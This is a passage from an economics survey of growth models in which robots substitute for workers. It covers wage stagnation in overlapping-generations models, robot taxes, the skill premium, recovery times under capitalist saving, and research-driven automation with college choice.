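With α and s both at 1/3 and a constant population, robots are worth investing in only if A exceeds about 2.83. Below this value, wages are too low for robots to return as much as factories, and the economy behaves like an ordinary Diamond model. Faster population growth raises the threshold because it spreads savings over more workers, leaving less traditional capital for each.

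The next table applies these equations to an economy with a productivity factor of 4. The figures are calculated from the model; Gasteiger and Prettner do not report them.

| Steady state, per worker | Without robots | With robots |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional capital | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Robots | 0 | 0.14 |
| Return on one unit of capital | 1.50 | 2.12 |
| Wage | 2.51 | 2.12 |
| Output | 3.77 | 3.61 |
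| Consumption when young | 1.68 | 1.41 |
| Consumption when old | 1.26 | 1.49 |

Robots lower the steady-state wage by 16 percent and output by 4 percent. Over both periods of life, people lose the equivalent of about 6 percent of their consumption. Savers still have good reason to buy robots, because each one earns more by switching from factories to robots and is too small to affect wages. When everyone switches, wages fall, but the next generation of workers bears the loss.

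If A is above about 11, robots raise output per worker, because the higher productivity of an economy with plenty of robots outweighs the lower saving. They still lower the wage and lifetime utility, and by more as A rises. In this model, the loss of output therefore depends much more on the parameter values than the fall in wages does.

### Longer working lives, bequests and imperfect substitutes

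Since the result depends on who saves, Gasteiger and Prettner check whether other assumptions about saving would restore growth. They first let people work for two periods and retire in the third. Middle-aged workers can then save from asset income as well as wages, but growth still stops. Each person starts life with nothing and spends everything before death, so with a constant wage and a constant return, every generation accumulates the same amount.

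Bequests could break this pattern because heirs receive wealth they did not earn. Gasteiger and Prettner model bequests in two ways. In the first, parents enjoy giving and pass on a fixed share of their wages and inheritance, and the economy always ends up stagnating. In the second, parents care directly about their children's welfare, which links the generations into something close to a representative household. This version allows growth only if parents give their children's welfare more weight than their own, which Gasteiger and Prettner regard as outside the usual range.

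These two findings depend on setting A to 1, which makes a robot with the output of one worker very expensive. With α at 1/3, such a robot earns back only 53 percent of its cost over a generation, and savers in the basic model would not buy one at any plausible saving rate. If A is 4 and people give old age half the weight of youth, families that care equally about themselves and their children increase their consumption by about 6 percent per generation, or only 0.2 percent a year. If parents instead leave bequests because they enjoy giving, and pass on a third of their resources, growth continues forever when A is above about 5.7. An economy in which people save only from wages stagnates at any value of A, but bequests can sustain growth if A is high enough.

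Gasteiger and Prettner also replace perfect substitution with an elasticity of 2 between robots and workers. Wages then rise as robots accumulate, which lets the young save more, but wages rise more slowly than the number of robots. Once robots do most of the work, quadrupling the number of robots per worker only doubles the wage. The young then save twice as much, but replacing the capital stock requires about four times as much saving, so accumulation stops. Their simulation, which also allows the saving share to respond to the interest rate, ends in a steady state with constant income.

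In the two-sector model of Sachs and colleagues, low-saving economies can still grow if wages keep pace with the stock of robots. One sector makes goods that robots can produce, including more robots. The other provides services that need workers, and consumers spend a fixed share of their budgets on them. If robots become productive enough, they do all the work in the first sector and all workers move to the second. Adding robots then raises income, spending on human services and the price of those services. Wages and saving both rise in proportion to the stock of capital.

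With the parameters of the first simulation, growth becomes permanent only if each unit of robot capital returns more than about 7.6 units over a generation, or about 7 percent a year over thirty years. In the simulation, the return rises only from 1.25 to 2, and every generation after the first loses. Small improvements in robots therefore tend to make later generations poorer, while a very large one can make them richer. With improvements of intermediate size, the economy may alternate between good and bad generations, because high wages in one period pay for enough robots to depress wages in the next.

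The results of these models differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about what people buy as they get richer. In the two-sector version, people never lose their taste for services provided by humans. Sachs and colleagues say they have no strong intuition about whether new technology will move spending towards such services or away from them. If spending moves towards goods made by robots, the tendency towards immiserization strengthens.

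### A tax on robots

Gasteiger and Prettner examine a robot tax in the version of their model with imperfect substitutes. Firms pay the tax when they use robots, and the government gives the revenue to working-age adults. Savers respond by buying fewer robots and more traditional capital, such as factories. This raises wages, and workers save part of both the higher wage and the government payment. If the tax is too high, it reduces the return on all capital and discourages saving, so output eventually falls.

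In their simulation, steady-state welfare is highest with a 55 percent tax on robots. The best rate is 57 percent if robots are somewhat worse substitutes for workers, and 54 percent if they are somewhat better. The welfare gain is only a few hundredths of a percent of output. One reason is that robots make up less than half a percent of the economy's capital, as solving their equations shows, so a tax on them cannot change much.

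Robots matter more in the example with a productivity factor of 4 and perfect substitutes, and a tax is also more useful there. A rate of about 68 percent is enough to stop savers from buying robots, which brings the wage back to 2.51 and output back to 3.77. Later generations recover all they lost. But people who own robots when the tax begins earn less in retirement, so the tax does not benefit every generation, unlike the transfers designed by Sachs and colleagues.

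Even the best robot tax only raises the level of income. It cannot start lasting growth, because people still save only from their wages, and wages still rise too slowly. Gasteiger and Prettner add two practical objections. Their model assumes a closed economy, but if only one country taxed robots, firms might move production abroad and export the goods back. The model also holds technology fixed. If companies develop new machines for profit, a robot tax may slow innovation and leave later generations poorer.

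### What happens to the skill premium

With only one group of workers, the model cannot include a skill premium. *Automation and its Implication for Education and Fertility* (Schleifer, 2023) sets out an overlapping-generations model with two groups of workers, which Lankisch developed in his thesis. Lankisch's model uses the two-skill production function from the previous section. The number of workers in each group is a fixed share of the population, and both groups save the same share of their wages.

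The formula for the skill premium is the same as before, so each additional robot raises it. But the number of robots can no longer grow forever. High-skilled wages may rise as robots accumulate, but less than proportionally. If the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work is 1.5, doubling the number of robots eventually raises high-skilled wages by at most 59 percent. Saving from these wages cannot keep up with the cost of replacing a growing stock of capital. Schleifer shows that if the stock is large enough, the next generation owns less than the present one. Without technological progress, the premium therefore stops rising, whereas in the model with a fixed saving rate out of all income it can rise without limit.

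In an example with four low-skilled workers for every high-skilled one, equal weights, and α, γ and the saving share all at 1/3, the premium without robots is 2.52, as in the earlier example with these workers. With a productivity factor of 4, savers buy no robots, because the threshold is now about 5.9. With a factor of 10 they buy some, and the calculated steady state changes as follows.

| Steady state | Without robots | With robots |
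|---|---|---|
| Traditional capital per worker | 1.43 | 0.85 |
| Low-skilled wage | 3.30 | 2.41 |
| High-skilled wage | 8.32 | 7.45 |
| Skill premium | 2.52 | 3.09 |

The skill premium rises by 23 percent, but high-skilled workers also earn less than they would without robots. Working with more robots raises their wages, but they lose more because savers have moved money out of the buildings and equipment that all workers use.

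Most of the change happens within one generation, and the premium then stays close to 3.09 unless technology improves again. If the productivity factor doubles to 20, the premium rises to about 4.5. The model can therefore produce a premium that rises for a century only if productivity keeps improving, because people save only from their wages and don't reinvest the income from robots in more robots.

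Schleifer then lets people choose whether to become skilled, using a model of education and family size by the economist Hung-Ju Chen. Training takes a fixed share of a person's working time, and raising children also takes time. Everyone has the same abilities, so people are willing to remain low-skilled only if both choices give them the same lifetime utility. This requires

wₛ/wᵤ = (1 − σ)^(−(1+ν+β)/(1+β))

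where σ is the share of time spent on training, ν is the weight that people give to having children and β is the weight on old age. If training takes 20 percent of working time, ν is 0.3 and β is 0.5, the premium is 1.31.

The formula for the skill premium does not include the number of robots. When more robots push the premium above the level the formula gives, more people train until the premium returns to that level. In her discussion, Schleifer describes a premium that rises with automation and then falls as workers move into skilled jobs. Her equations imply that the premium stays constant while there are both skilled and low-skilled workers, and that automation instead increases the skilled share of the workforce. If robots become numerous enough, everyone trains. The premium given by the formula then rises with the number of robots again, but no low-skilled workers remain to receive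 the lower wage. The economy still does not grow in the long run, and birth rates fall because skilled workers have fewer children.

Automation increases skills in Schleifer's model but reduces them in the model of Sachs and Kotlikoff, mainly because the two models differ in what training requires. In Schleifer's model it takes time, which everyone has. In the model of Sachs and Kotlikoff, young people pay for training out of their wages, so they can buy less of it when machines reduce those wages. Machines also become a better investment for them. Real students need both time and money, and those from poor families often depend on loans or public funding. The effect of robots on the skill premium may therefore depend on how a country pays for education as well as on what robots can do.

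The limit on the premium in the model with fixed groups depends on the same saving assumption as the stagnation result. Gasteiger and Prettner argue that an assumption about saving that usually makes little difference to growth theory becomes decisive when capital can replace workers. They stress that they do not consider stagnation the likely outcome of automation, or the overlapping-generations model more realistic than one with a representative household. They write that it is an empirical question which assumption is closer to the truth.

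## Capital owners who save, and how long wages take to recover

Most American wage earners spend what they earn, so they fund little of the country's investment. Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018), in *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, raise this objection to the overlapping-generations models and build a family of models in which the owners of capital do the saving. When robots depress wages in these models, profits rise and investment rises with them. Wages can then recover, but this may take decades.

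### Production, saving and the shock

In the benchmark version, all workers have the same skills. Robots and workers together supply labour services, V, which firms combine with traditional capital:

Y = F(K, V), with V = f(L, b·P)

Here b is the productivity of a robot, and both F and f are CES functions. The elasticity of substitution is σ₁ between traditional capital and labour services, and σ₂ between robots and workers. Berg and colleagues set σ₁ at 0.5. They knew of no econometric estimate of σ₂ and tried values from 2.5 to infinity. Their robots include computers, artificial intelligence and sensors as well as industrial machines. At the start, traditional capital earns 35 percent of income, robots 4 percent and workers 61 percent.

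Workers consume their whole wage. Capitalists live forever and discount the future at 6 percent a year, and capital wears out at 5 percent a year. Capitalists add to their capital as long as it earns more than the sum of these rates, so in any steady state both kinds of capital earn exactly 11 percent. Installing capital quickly is expensive, so they spread the adjustment over many years.

The shock is a tripling of robot productivity. A tenth of the improvement arrives at once, and 90 percent of it within fifteen years.

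### Why wages fall and then rise

Before anyone has had time to invest, better robots lower the wage if

σ₂ > σ₁ / (traditional capital's share of income)

This is Sachs and Kotlikoff's condition with traditional capital in place of high-skilled workers. With these numbers the threshold is 1.43, so the wage falls even at the lowest value of σ₂ that Berg and colleagues try.

After that, the wage depends on how fast the two capital stocks grow. With σ₂ at 2.5, the model's equations imply that 10 percent more robot work initially lowers the wage by about 0.2 percent, while 10 percent more traditional capital raises it by about 7 percent. But robot work grows many times faster than traditional capital, and each further increase lowers the wage more as robots supply a larger share of labour services.

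Capitalists at first pay for robots partly by investing less in traditional capital, meaning buildings and ordinary equipment. Traditional capital shrinks by 4 percent in five years and regains its starting level only in year fourteen. By then the robots have made it scarce, and its high return draws investment back. The wage regains its starting level after twenty years and ends up 24 percent higher. If traditional capital could not grow, the wage would end up 11 percent lower.

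The long-run gain follows from competition. Once the return on capital is back at 11 percent, firms pay the same as before for traditional capital and less for the work of a robot. Since they cannot keep a profit, the saving must go to workers. For small improvements,

% change in wage = (robots' share of income / workers' share) × % change in b

Output grows much faster than wages, by 71 percent, so labour's share of income falls from 61 to 44 percent. Over the whole path, capitalists gain the equivalent of 23.7 percent of their initial consumption. Workers lose about 1 percent, because the decades of low wages come first and they discount the later gains.

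The argument depends on the return on capital going back to its original level. *Uneven Growth*, by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, develops a theory in which automation raises the return on wealth, which makes stagnant wages more likely. In the benchmark of Berg and colleagues, the entire 24 percent wage gain would disappear if the return settled at about 13.3 percent instead of 11 percent.

### How long the recovery takes

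Berg and colleagues also model jobs that robots cannot do, because economists who are optimistic about automation often point to them. In this version, about half of the workforce does tasks that go with traditional capital, and workers can move freely between these tasks and the ones that robots can do. Wages then take 27 years to recover in the base case, up from 20, because displaced workers crowd into the safe jobs and push down pay there, and because the later gain from traditional capital is smaller. The table shows how the recovery time varies in this version.

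| Elasticity between robots and workers (σ₂) | Rise in robot productivity | Years until the wage regains its starting level |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 50% | 20 |
| 2.5 | 200% | 27 |
| 5 | 200% | 38 |
| 10 | 50% | 142 |
| 20 | 20% | more than 283 |

The elasticity of substitution between robots and workers, σ₂, matters most. When the two are nearly interchangeable, even a slight improvement in robots makes it worthwhile to build huge numbers of them, and human labour takes a long time to become scarce enough for wages to rise. With σ₂ at 20, investment in robots immediately jumps from 1.8 to 6.2 percent of output, and after fifty years it has reached 8.4 percent and is still rising.

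A high elasticity also makes the eventual gain larger. When robot productivity triples, raising σ₂ from 2.5 to 5 increases the fall in the wage from about 5 percent to 21 percent and the long-run gain from about 20 percent to 71 percent. Workers who live through the fall therefore earn less, and most of the later gains go to people who start work after them.

Berg and colleagues write that no other single parameter has much effect on the depth or length of the fall, but some of their own results show sizeable effects. With σ₂ at 5, recovery takes between 24 and 46 years depending on the cost of installing capital, and the quickest recovery follows the deepest fall, 36 percent. Raising σ₁ from 0.5 to 1 prevents the fall when σ₂ is 2.5, but lengthens it from 38 to 51 years when σ₂ is 5. The shortest low-wage phase they report for a tripling of robot productivity, 12 years, requires favourable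 values of several parameters at once. Recovery times of a generation or more are thus common in these simulations, but the exact number of years depends too much on the parameter values to mean much.

### When robots replace only low-skilled workers

In the version with a skill premium, high-skilled workers operate the traditional capital and robots compete only with low-skilled workers. Workers cannot move between the two groups. High-skilled workers now save and invest as capitalists do, while low-skilled workers still save nothing. The premium starts at 2, and robot productivity quadruples.

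The table gives the long-run outcomes of the three runs that Berg and colleagues present, calculated from their equations. The additional elasticity, σ₃, is between traditional capital and high-skilled workers, and σ₁ is now between the combination of those two and low-skill work.

| Long-run result | σ₂ = 2.5, σ₁ = 0.67, σ₃ = 0.33 | σ₂ = 5, σ₁ = 0.5, σ₃ = 0.5 | σ₂ = 5, σ₁ = 1, σ₃ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
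| Low-skilled wage | −26% | −56% | −44% |
| High-skilled wage | +68% | +112% | +157% |
| Skill premium | 4.6 | 9.6 | 9.2 |
| Output | +30% | +46% | +105% |
| Low-skilled workers' share of income (31% at the start) | 18% | 9% | 8% |

These figures agree with the ranges Berg and colleagues report, except for the smallest rise in the high-skilled wage, which Berg and colleagues put at 56 percent.

Low-skilled wages never recover in any of these runs. Competition still ensures that the average wage rises in the long run, but high-skilled workers can gain more than the total increase, leaving low-skilled workers worse off. This happens whenever σ₂ exceeds a threshold between about 1 and 2, depending on σ₁. All the values of σ₂ that Berg and colleagues consider plausible are above that threshold. The skill premium rises under even weaker conditions. If σ₃ equals σ₁, it rises whenever robots replace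 low-skilled workers more easily than the other inputs do.

In the model of Bloom and colleagues, low-skilled wages grow without limit only if the elasticity of substitution between low-skill and high-skill work is above 1. Berg and colleagues set the comparable elasticity, σ₁, at 1 or below, so additional low-skill work soon adds little to output, whether workers or machines do it.

Adding a sector that cannot use robots, such as home nursing or primary education, does not prevent losses for low-skilled workers either. In the two runs that Berg and colleagues show, these workers lose more during the transition than they do without the sector, though slightly less in the very long run. Higher incomes raise demand for such services, but displaced workers move into the sector and limit the rise in prices. In their searches, both groups gained only when robots improved a little and were not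 very close substitutes for workers, and then by just a few percent.

### How many savers growth needs

If robots are perfect substitutes for workers in the benchmark version, the return on capital settles at a floor. Leaving aside the cost of installing capital, capitalists then increase their consumption for ever at the rate

g = τ·(r − ρ − δ)

where r is the return on capital, ρ the rate at which capitalists discount the future, δ the rate of depreciation and τ their willingness to postpone consumption. In the example that Berg and colleagues give, robot productivity rises by two thirds, and the wage settles 13.4 percent below its starting level. With installation costs included, their equations imply growth of about 1 percent a year. Growth and wage recovery are therefore separate matters, since here the economy grows without end and the wage never comes back.

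The economy stagnated when people saved only from wages, but a few households that save from capital income are enough to overturn that result. Sasaki (2021), in *Growth and income distribution in an economy with dynasties and overlapping generations*, models both kinds of household in an economy without robots. Capitalists belong to dynasties that plan over an infinite horizon, while workers form overlapping generations. In the long run, either workers own all the wealth or capitalists own part of it. Sasaki finds that realistic parameters lead to the second outcome, which is named after the economist Luigi Pasinetti.

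Suppose such an economy also has robots that are perfect substitutes for workers. Workers' saving still stagnates, but the dynasties' wealth grows without limit if the return on capital, after depreciation, exceeds the rate at which they discount the future. Growth therefore resumes even if the dynasties are a small minority, and they end up owning nearly everything. Jacobs (2024), in *The Pasinetti theorem in a task‐based model of automation*, finds a similar outcome through a different mechanism. As capital becomes more productive, firms automate more tasks, and the economy can shift from workers owning all the wealth to capitalists owning all of it.

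*Automation, Economic Growth, and the Income Distribution in a Two‐Class Economy* (Ogawa, Hagiwara and colleagues, 2025), which Sasaki co-wrote, instead gives each class a fixed saving rate. If capitalists save more than a threshold share of their income, output per person grows forever and the income gap between the classes keeps widening, whatever workers save. Below the threshold, growth stops and the gap becomes constant. The AK arithmetic for one kind of worker gives a rough idea of the threshold. If each unit of capital earns 0.53 a year, depreciation is 5 percent and the population grows by 1 percent, capitalists' wealth per person grows once they save more than 0.06/0.53, or about 11 percent, of their income. Wealthy families could easily save that much, but a return of 53 percent a year is far above anything real investors earn, and at a return of 11 percent the threshold would be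 55 percent.

Redistribution is harder when growth depends on capitalists' saving. Ogawa and colleagues find that a robot tax on capitalists narrows the income gap but slows growth. Berg and colleagues calculate that transfers worth about a third of the increase in capitalists' net income would protect workers throughout the twenty-year fall in wages in the benchmark, but they assume the money can be raised without discouraging investment. *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* drops that assumption in a model of workers and entrepreneurs fitted to the United States. Workers in this model do best if the government lowers both capital taxes and transfers during the transition. This policy raises their welfare by 0.7 percent and entrepreneurs' welfare by 21.6 percent.

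### Education and age

Berg and colleagues hold the number of high-skilled workers fixed because, they argue, the supply of skill hardly responds to the premium. They cite data on American men with less than ten years' experience, among whom graduates' share of hours worked stayed at about 40 percent between 1975 and 2015 while the premium rose by 80 percent. But that group is narrow, and figures from Autor and colleagues show that the relative supply of graduates grew strongly across the whole workforce.

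The choice matters a great deal in the mildest of the three runs. At the start, about 33 percent of workers are high-skilled. If enough people trained to bring the premium back from 4.6 to 2, this share would reach 58 percent and, by the same equations, both wages would be about 32 percent above their starting level, before the cost of training. In the run with σ₂ at 5 and the other elasticities at 0.5, fewer than one worker in 400 could remain low-skilled if the premium were to return to 2. Berg and colleagues ask whether education could offset the wage losses at an acceptable cost, and how long it would take, but they can't answer these questions with their model because it doesn't include schools, fees or years of study.

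People in the model also do not age, and savers never retire and spend their wealth. A single representative worker lives forever, through both the fall in wages and the recovery, and the 1 percent welfare loss is calculated over that whole infinite life. A real worker who is 45 when robots improve would retire before a 27-year recovery was complete, while someone who starts work thirty years later would earn only the higher wage.

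The division into savers and non-savers is also crude. In *Uneven Growth* (2022), the published version of their paper, Moll and colleagues object that models with only capitalists and workers cannot explain why the highest-paid people usually also have large capital incomes. The version with high-skilled savers partly meets this objection, but it merges capitalists and all high-skilled workers into one household, so a newly qualified teacher with student debt shares in the profits from robots as fully as a factory owner.

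## Research that creates the machines, and the choice to go to college

The models so far take improvements in machines as given. *The Lost Race Against the Machine* (Prettner and Strulik, 2017) instead models invention as work done by graduates. The machines that researchers design do the work of people without degrees, and young people consider the resulting wages when they decide whether to go to college. An increase in the number of graduates makes their labour less scarce, which lowers the skill premium. But some of those graduates go into research, and the machines they design raise the premium again.

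### Who goes to college

People live for three periods of about 25 years each. They may study in the first, they work and save in the second, and they retire in the third. Everyone saves the same share of their wages. The country can borrow abroad at a fixed interest rate, so low domestic saving does not limit the number of machines, unlike in the economies where generations save only from their wages.

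College costs time and effort but no money. Ability, a, is spread evenly across the population between 0 and 1. A person of ability a must spend the following share of their youth studying to get a degree:

e = ψ/a − θ

In the main calibration, ψ is 0.8 and θ is 0.55. The most able student needs a quarter of the available time, and someone with an ability of 0.7 needs 59 percent. Someone with an ability of 0.52 needs all of it. Below that level a degree would take more time than a young person has, so no wage is high enough to make studying possible. This ability floor is

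ψ/(1 + θ) = 0.8/1.55 ≈ 0.52

About 52 percent of people therefore never get a degree, however large the skill premium becomes.

People above the floor compare the effort with the reward. With logarithmic utility, they study if

−B·ln(1 − e) < β(1 + β)·ln(wₛ/wᵤ)

B is the weight that people give to effort, and β is the weight they give to the next period of life. The right-hand side is the benefit of earning a graduate's wage, which also pays for a more comfortable retirement. Solving for ability gives the education threshold:

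a* = ψ/[1 + θ − (wᵤ/wₛ)^k], with k = β(1 + β)/B

Everyone with an ability above a* goes to college. The 2017 paper makes an algebraic slip here by multiplying the wage ratio by exp(k) instead of raising it to the power k. Both versions have the same floor, but they imply very different responses to the premium. The table uses the paper's parameters, which give k = 0.25.

| Skill premium | Graduates, formula as printed | Graduates, corrected formula |
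|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 0% |
| 3 | 29% | 0% |
| 5 | 38% | 9% |
| 10 | 44% | 19% |
| 20 | 46% | 26% |
| No limit | 48% | 48% |

The published simulation evidently uses the printed formula, because the production side of the model gives a premium of roughly 3 when 30 percent of people have degrees. With the corrected formula, the premium would have to be about 36 for that many people to go to college. Other values of B, ψ and θ could bring the corrected version closer to the data, but the dates in the published simulation are unreliable.

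The slip does not affect the main argument about supply. A rising premium draws more people into college until nearly everyone who is able to study does so. After that, the number of graduates can no longer grow relative to everyone else, so supply no longer limits the premium.

### Why non-graduates' wages stop growing

Prettner and Strulik write L_c for graduates and L_s for everyone else. In the notation of the earlier sections, with Lₛ for graduates who work in production and Lᵤ for people without degrees, their production function is

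Y = Lₛ^(1−α)·(Lᵤ^α + Σxᵢ^α)

Here xᵢ is the number of machines of type i, and the sum runs over all the types that researchers have designed so far. All the capital in this economy is automation capital, so there are no factories or ordinary tools that could make non-graduates more productive.

Differentiating output with respect to each kind of labour gives the two wages:

wₛ = (1 − α)·Y/Lₛ

wᵤ = α·(Lₛ/Lᵤ)^(1−α)

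Graduates in production share a fixed fraction of output, so their wage rises whenever output per graduate rises. The second formula, which gives the non-graduate wage, does not include the number of machines. Suppose machines contribute as much to the sum in brackets as non-graduates do, and researchers then double the number of machine types. The sum, output and the graduate wage all grow by half, while non-graduates earn the same as before. Their wage can rise only if they become scarcer relative to graduates in production, and this stops when the ability floor takes effect.

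Labour's share of income falls towards 1 − α as the part earned by non-graduates shrinks to zero. It does not fall further, because machines cannot do graduates' work. Since both groups save at the same rate, graduates also end up owning nearly all the wealth.

Prettner and Strulik describe the machines as perfect substitutes for non-graduates, but the elasticity of substitution between non-graduates and any type of machine is actually 1/(1 − α), or 2.2 when α is 0.55. Under Sachs and Kotlikoff's condition, low-skilled wages fall when this elasticity exceeds 1 divided by graduates' share of income. That share is 0.45 here, so the threshold is also 2.2, and low-skilled wages stay constant. They fell in the earlier robot models, where substitution was perfect.

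The loss of work to machines and the gain from higher output therefore cancel out exactly in the model, leaving non-graduates' wages constant. Research would lower these wages if machines were slightly closer substitutes, and raise them if machines were slightly worse substitutes. The constant wage comes from using the same exponent, α, for workers, machines and their joint share of income. This simplifies the mathematics, but there is no particular reason to expect it in a real economy.

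### How research feeds on education

New machine types come from graduates who work in research. If A is the number of existing types and L_A the number of researchers, the next generation gains

δ·A^φ·L_A^λ

new types. The parameter δ measures researchers' productivity, and φ measures how much earlier designs help them. A λ below 1 means that researchers partly duplicate each other's work. With λ at 0.3, doubling their number raises the output of new designs by only 23 percent.

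In Prettner and Strulik's model, a patent lasts one generation, which they compare with the actual term of about 20 years. During that time its owner sells the machine above cost, by 82 percent when α is 0.55. This profit pays the researchers. Graduates move between research and production until both pay the same.

An economy with more graduates employs more of them in research, which raises its growth rate permanently if φ is 1 and temporarily if φ is below 1. Schooling here raises the demand for skill as well as affecting the supply, whereas in the standard race between education and technology it affects only the supply. A government that sends more people to college lowers the skill premium at first but may make it grow faster later.

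Prettner and Strulik cite Berman and colleagues, who attribute about 70 percent of the decline in production workers' share of the wage bill to research and computers. This supports a link between research and lower demand for these workers, but not the assumption that all research has this effect. In related models, research also creates new products or tasks for people to work on.

### The simulation from 1900

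Prettner and Strulik start their main simulation in 1900 with a constant population. They set φ at 1, δ at 1.6, λ at 0.3, β at 0.5 and B at 3. The interest rate is about 3 percent a year, so savings double within a generation. They choose the technology and education parameters to match three facts about the end of the twentieth century: total factor productivity growing by about 1.5 percent a year, a research share of about 2 percent, and about 30 percent of people holding college degrees.

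Growth is slow at first. As the premium rises, more people study and more graduates go into research, which speeds up growth until duplication among researchers limits it. The model implies that in the long run productivity grows by about 2.4 percent a year and about a tenth of all workers are researchers. The skill premium then grows at the same rate as output, so it rises by about 80 percent each generation, more than three times as fast as the American premium rose between 1979 and 2017.

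Non-graduates eventually earn about 1.4 times their original wage. This is an increase of about 0.1 percent a year over the three centuries in the published charts, and all of it comes from their growing scarcity. Their combined wages fall by 7 percent because there are fewer of them. Together, the rise in their wage and the fall in their combined wages imply that the share of graduates rises from between a fifth and a quarter to 48 percent.

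Inequality, as measured by the Gini coefficient, also rises throughout. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 1 when one person has everything. With two groups, and equal incomes within each group, it is the poorer group's share of the population minus its share of income. As non-graduates' share of income shrinks to zero, the coefficient therefore approaches a limit of 0.52, the share of people below the ability floor, even though the skill premium continues to grow. The eventual level of inequality on this measure depends on how many people can get through college, not on how fast technology advances.

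The result Prettner and Strulik emphasise most is that faster growth increases inequality, which they contrast with Thomas Piketty's argument that it reduces inequality. In their experiment, they raise researchers' productivity, δ, from 1.6 to 2. The economy grows faster at every date, more people study, and the Gini coefficient rises sooner. But its limit is still 0.52, because the ability floor has not changed.

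In the long run, the experiment produces growth of about 3 percent a year instead of 2.4 percent, but it also leaves non-graduates' wages about 4 percent lower than in the main simulation. Their wages are lower because research becomes so profitable that it draws graduates out of production, where they would have made non-graduates more productive.

The early part of the simulation is hard to accept as history. Its graduate share of a fifth or more is far above the actual American share in 1900. Prettner and Strulik also say that, for industry, it was reasonable until the 1990s to assume that technology helps all workers. By that account, their model does not apply to most of the simulation's first century.

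### Automation while productivity growth slows

Many economists doubt that automation can explain rising inequality, because productivity growth has been slow. Prettner and Strulik quote a *New York Times* editorial from February 2017 and the economist Jared Bernstein for the argument that output per hour would be rising faster if machines were displacing more and more workers.

They answer with a second simulation, fitted to American data since the mid-twentieth century. The main change is that φ is now 0.7, so each new design adds less to what researchers can do next. The table compares the two sets of parameters. The last two rows are calculated from ψ and θ.

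| | Main simulation | Slowing growth |
|---|---|---|
| Income share of graduates in production (1 − α), long run | 45% | 49% |
| Help from earlier designs (φ) | 1 | 0.7 |
| Effect of more researchers (λ) | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Productivity of researchers (δ) | 1.6 | 1.35 |
| Weight on the next period of life (β) | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Study parameters (ψ and θ) | 0.8 and 0.55 | 0.35 and −0.38 |
| Study time needed by the most able | 25% | 73% |
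| People who can never get a degree | 52% | 56% |

In the simulation, productivity growth falls slowly, to about 1 percent a year by the end of the twenty-first century. The skill premium, the share of graduates and inequality all continue to rise, and the Gini coefficient approaches 0.57. The simulation roughly matches the actual paths of productivity growth, research spending, investment and inequality.

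This shows that slower productivity growth is compatible with rising inequality from automation, but it is weak evidence that automation was the cause. In the model, every new design replaces non-graduates, so any positive productivity growth means more automation. Bernstein's argument is about how much of actual productivity growth comes from replacing workers. The model assumes that all of it does, so we can't use it to test that argument.

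The simulation also underpredicts the rise in the share of graduates. Prettner and Strulik suggest that their simple utility function may respond too slowly, or that people go to college for reasons other than pay. Both explanations cast doubt on the ability floor, which Prettner and Strulik infer from past college attendance. The floor is similar in the two simulations, at 52 and 56 percent, but only under very different assumptions about how hard college is. Better schools, easier courses or more time to study could lower the floor. If it fell to 30 percent, the highest possible share of graduates would rise to 70 percent and the long-run Gini coefficient would fall to 0.3, although the premium would still grow without limit.

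### Benefits, redistribution and a robot tax

In the March 2017 version, unemployment is a choice, and a 2 percent payroll tax on all wages pays for benefits. The revenue grows with graduates' wages, while non-graduates' wages hardly change. Benefits therefore rise from 52 percent of a non-graduate's wage in the early twenty-first century to 60 percent at the end of the century, and more of those who dislike working stop. This has little effect on the rest of the economy, since by then non-graduates produce only a small part of output.

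Another 2017 version, issued by the University of Göttingen under the same title, *The lost race against the machine*, replaces this with involuntary unemployment. Workers care about whether their pay is fair. If firms must pay non-graduates more than the market wage to meet that standard, they hire fewer non-graduates, and automation makes the problem worse as graduates' pay rises relative to theirs. In the first version, a lower benefit would bring people back to work. In the second, it would make the unemployed poorer without creating jobs for them, unless it also changed what workers regard as fair.

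The later versions also examine policies that might help non-graduates. Prettner and Strulik (2019), in *Innovation, Automation, and Inequality*, find that it is difficult to raise the incomes of low-skilled people through redistribution, whether funded by a progressive wage tax or a robot tax, as long as both education and technology respond to it. The journal version (2020) concludes more generally that standard policy proposals can have unintended effects on inequality, growth and welfare under either tax.

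The wage formulas from 2017 help explain why. Taxing graduates and paying the money to everyone else makes college less attractive, so fewer people go. If the share of graduates falls from 40 to 35 percent and research stays the same, non-graduates' wages fall by about 9 percent, because more of them work with fewer graduates. A transfer smaller than that loss would leave them worse off. Fewer graduates also means fewer researchers, so output and the revenue for future transfers grow more slowly.

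A robot tax does not directly affect non-graduates' wages in this model, because those wages do not depend on the number of machines. The tax makes machines more expensive and lowers graduates' pay, so the benefit to non-graduates depends largely on how the government spends the revenue. The tax also cannot raise wages by moving savings into traditional capital, as it does in Gasteiger and Prettner's stagnating economy, because this model has no traditional capital.

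Redistribution clearly helps the poor only when the share of people in higher education has stopped changing. Then a tax on graduates no longer affects how many people study, and non-graduates keep the whole transfer. The ability floor allows the skill premium to grow without limit, but it also makes redistribution more reliable, because once the share has stopped changing, nearly everyone who can study strongly prefers to.

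The effect of an education subsidy depends on who pays for it, and Prettner and Strulik find that subsidies may even reduce education. In the 2017 model, access to college is limited by time and ability rather than money, and a subsidy cannot give students more time. If the subsidy is funded by a tax on graduates' wages, students receive it now but later lose part of the wages that made studying worthwhile. Subsidies would probably work better where training costs money, as in the model of Sachs and Kotlikoff.

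These results assume that people foresee how taxes will affect their wages a generation later and change their plans accordingly. The model underpredicts the rise in graduates, which may suggest that most 18-year-olds choose college for other reasons. If so, the disincentive is smaller and redistribution works better than the model implies.

### Fewer children and longer lives

Prettner and Strulik treat population growth as given, but families decide on children and education together. *Automation, Education, and Population* (Peralta and Gil, 2021; revised version in the *Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization*, 2025) lets people choose both in an overlapping-generations model with research and automation. Real wages in the model can grow while birth rates either fall or rise. Peralta and Gil find this consistent with recent American birth rates by skill group.

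Peralta and Gil also report that the model's behaviour is consistent with American trends from 1970 to 2019. This check is useful but easy to pass, because automation, education and average age all rose fairly steadily over those fifty years, and a model can match such trends even if it has the causes wrong. A stronger test would be whether places or periods with unusually rapid automation also had the changes in education and births that the model implies.

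Family size also matters for research. When φ is below 1, productivity in Prettner and Strulik's model grows in the long run at the rate

(1 + n)^(λ/(1−φ)) − 1

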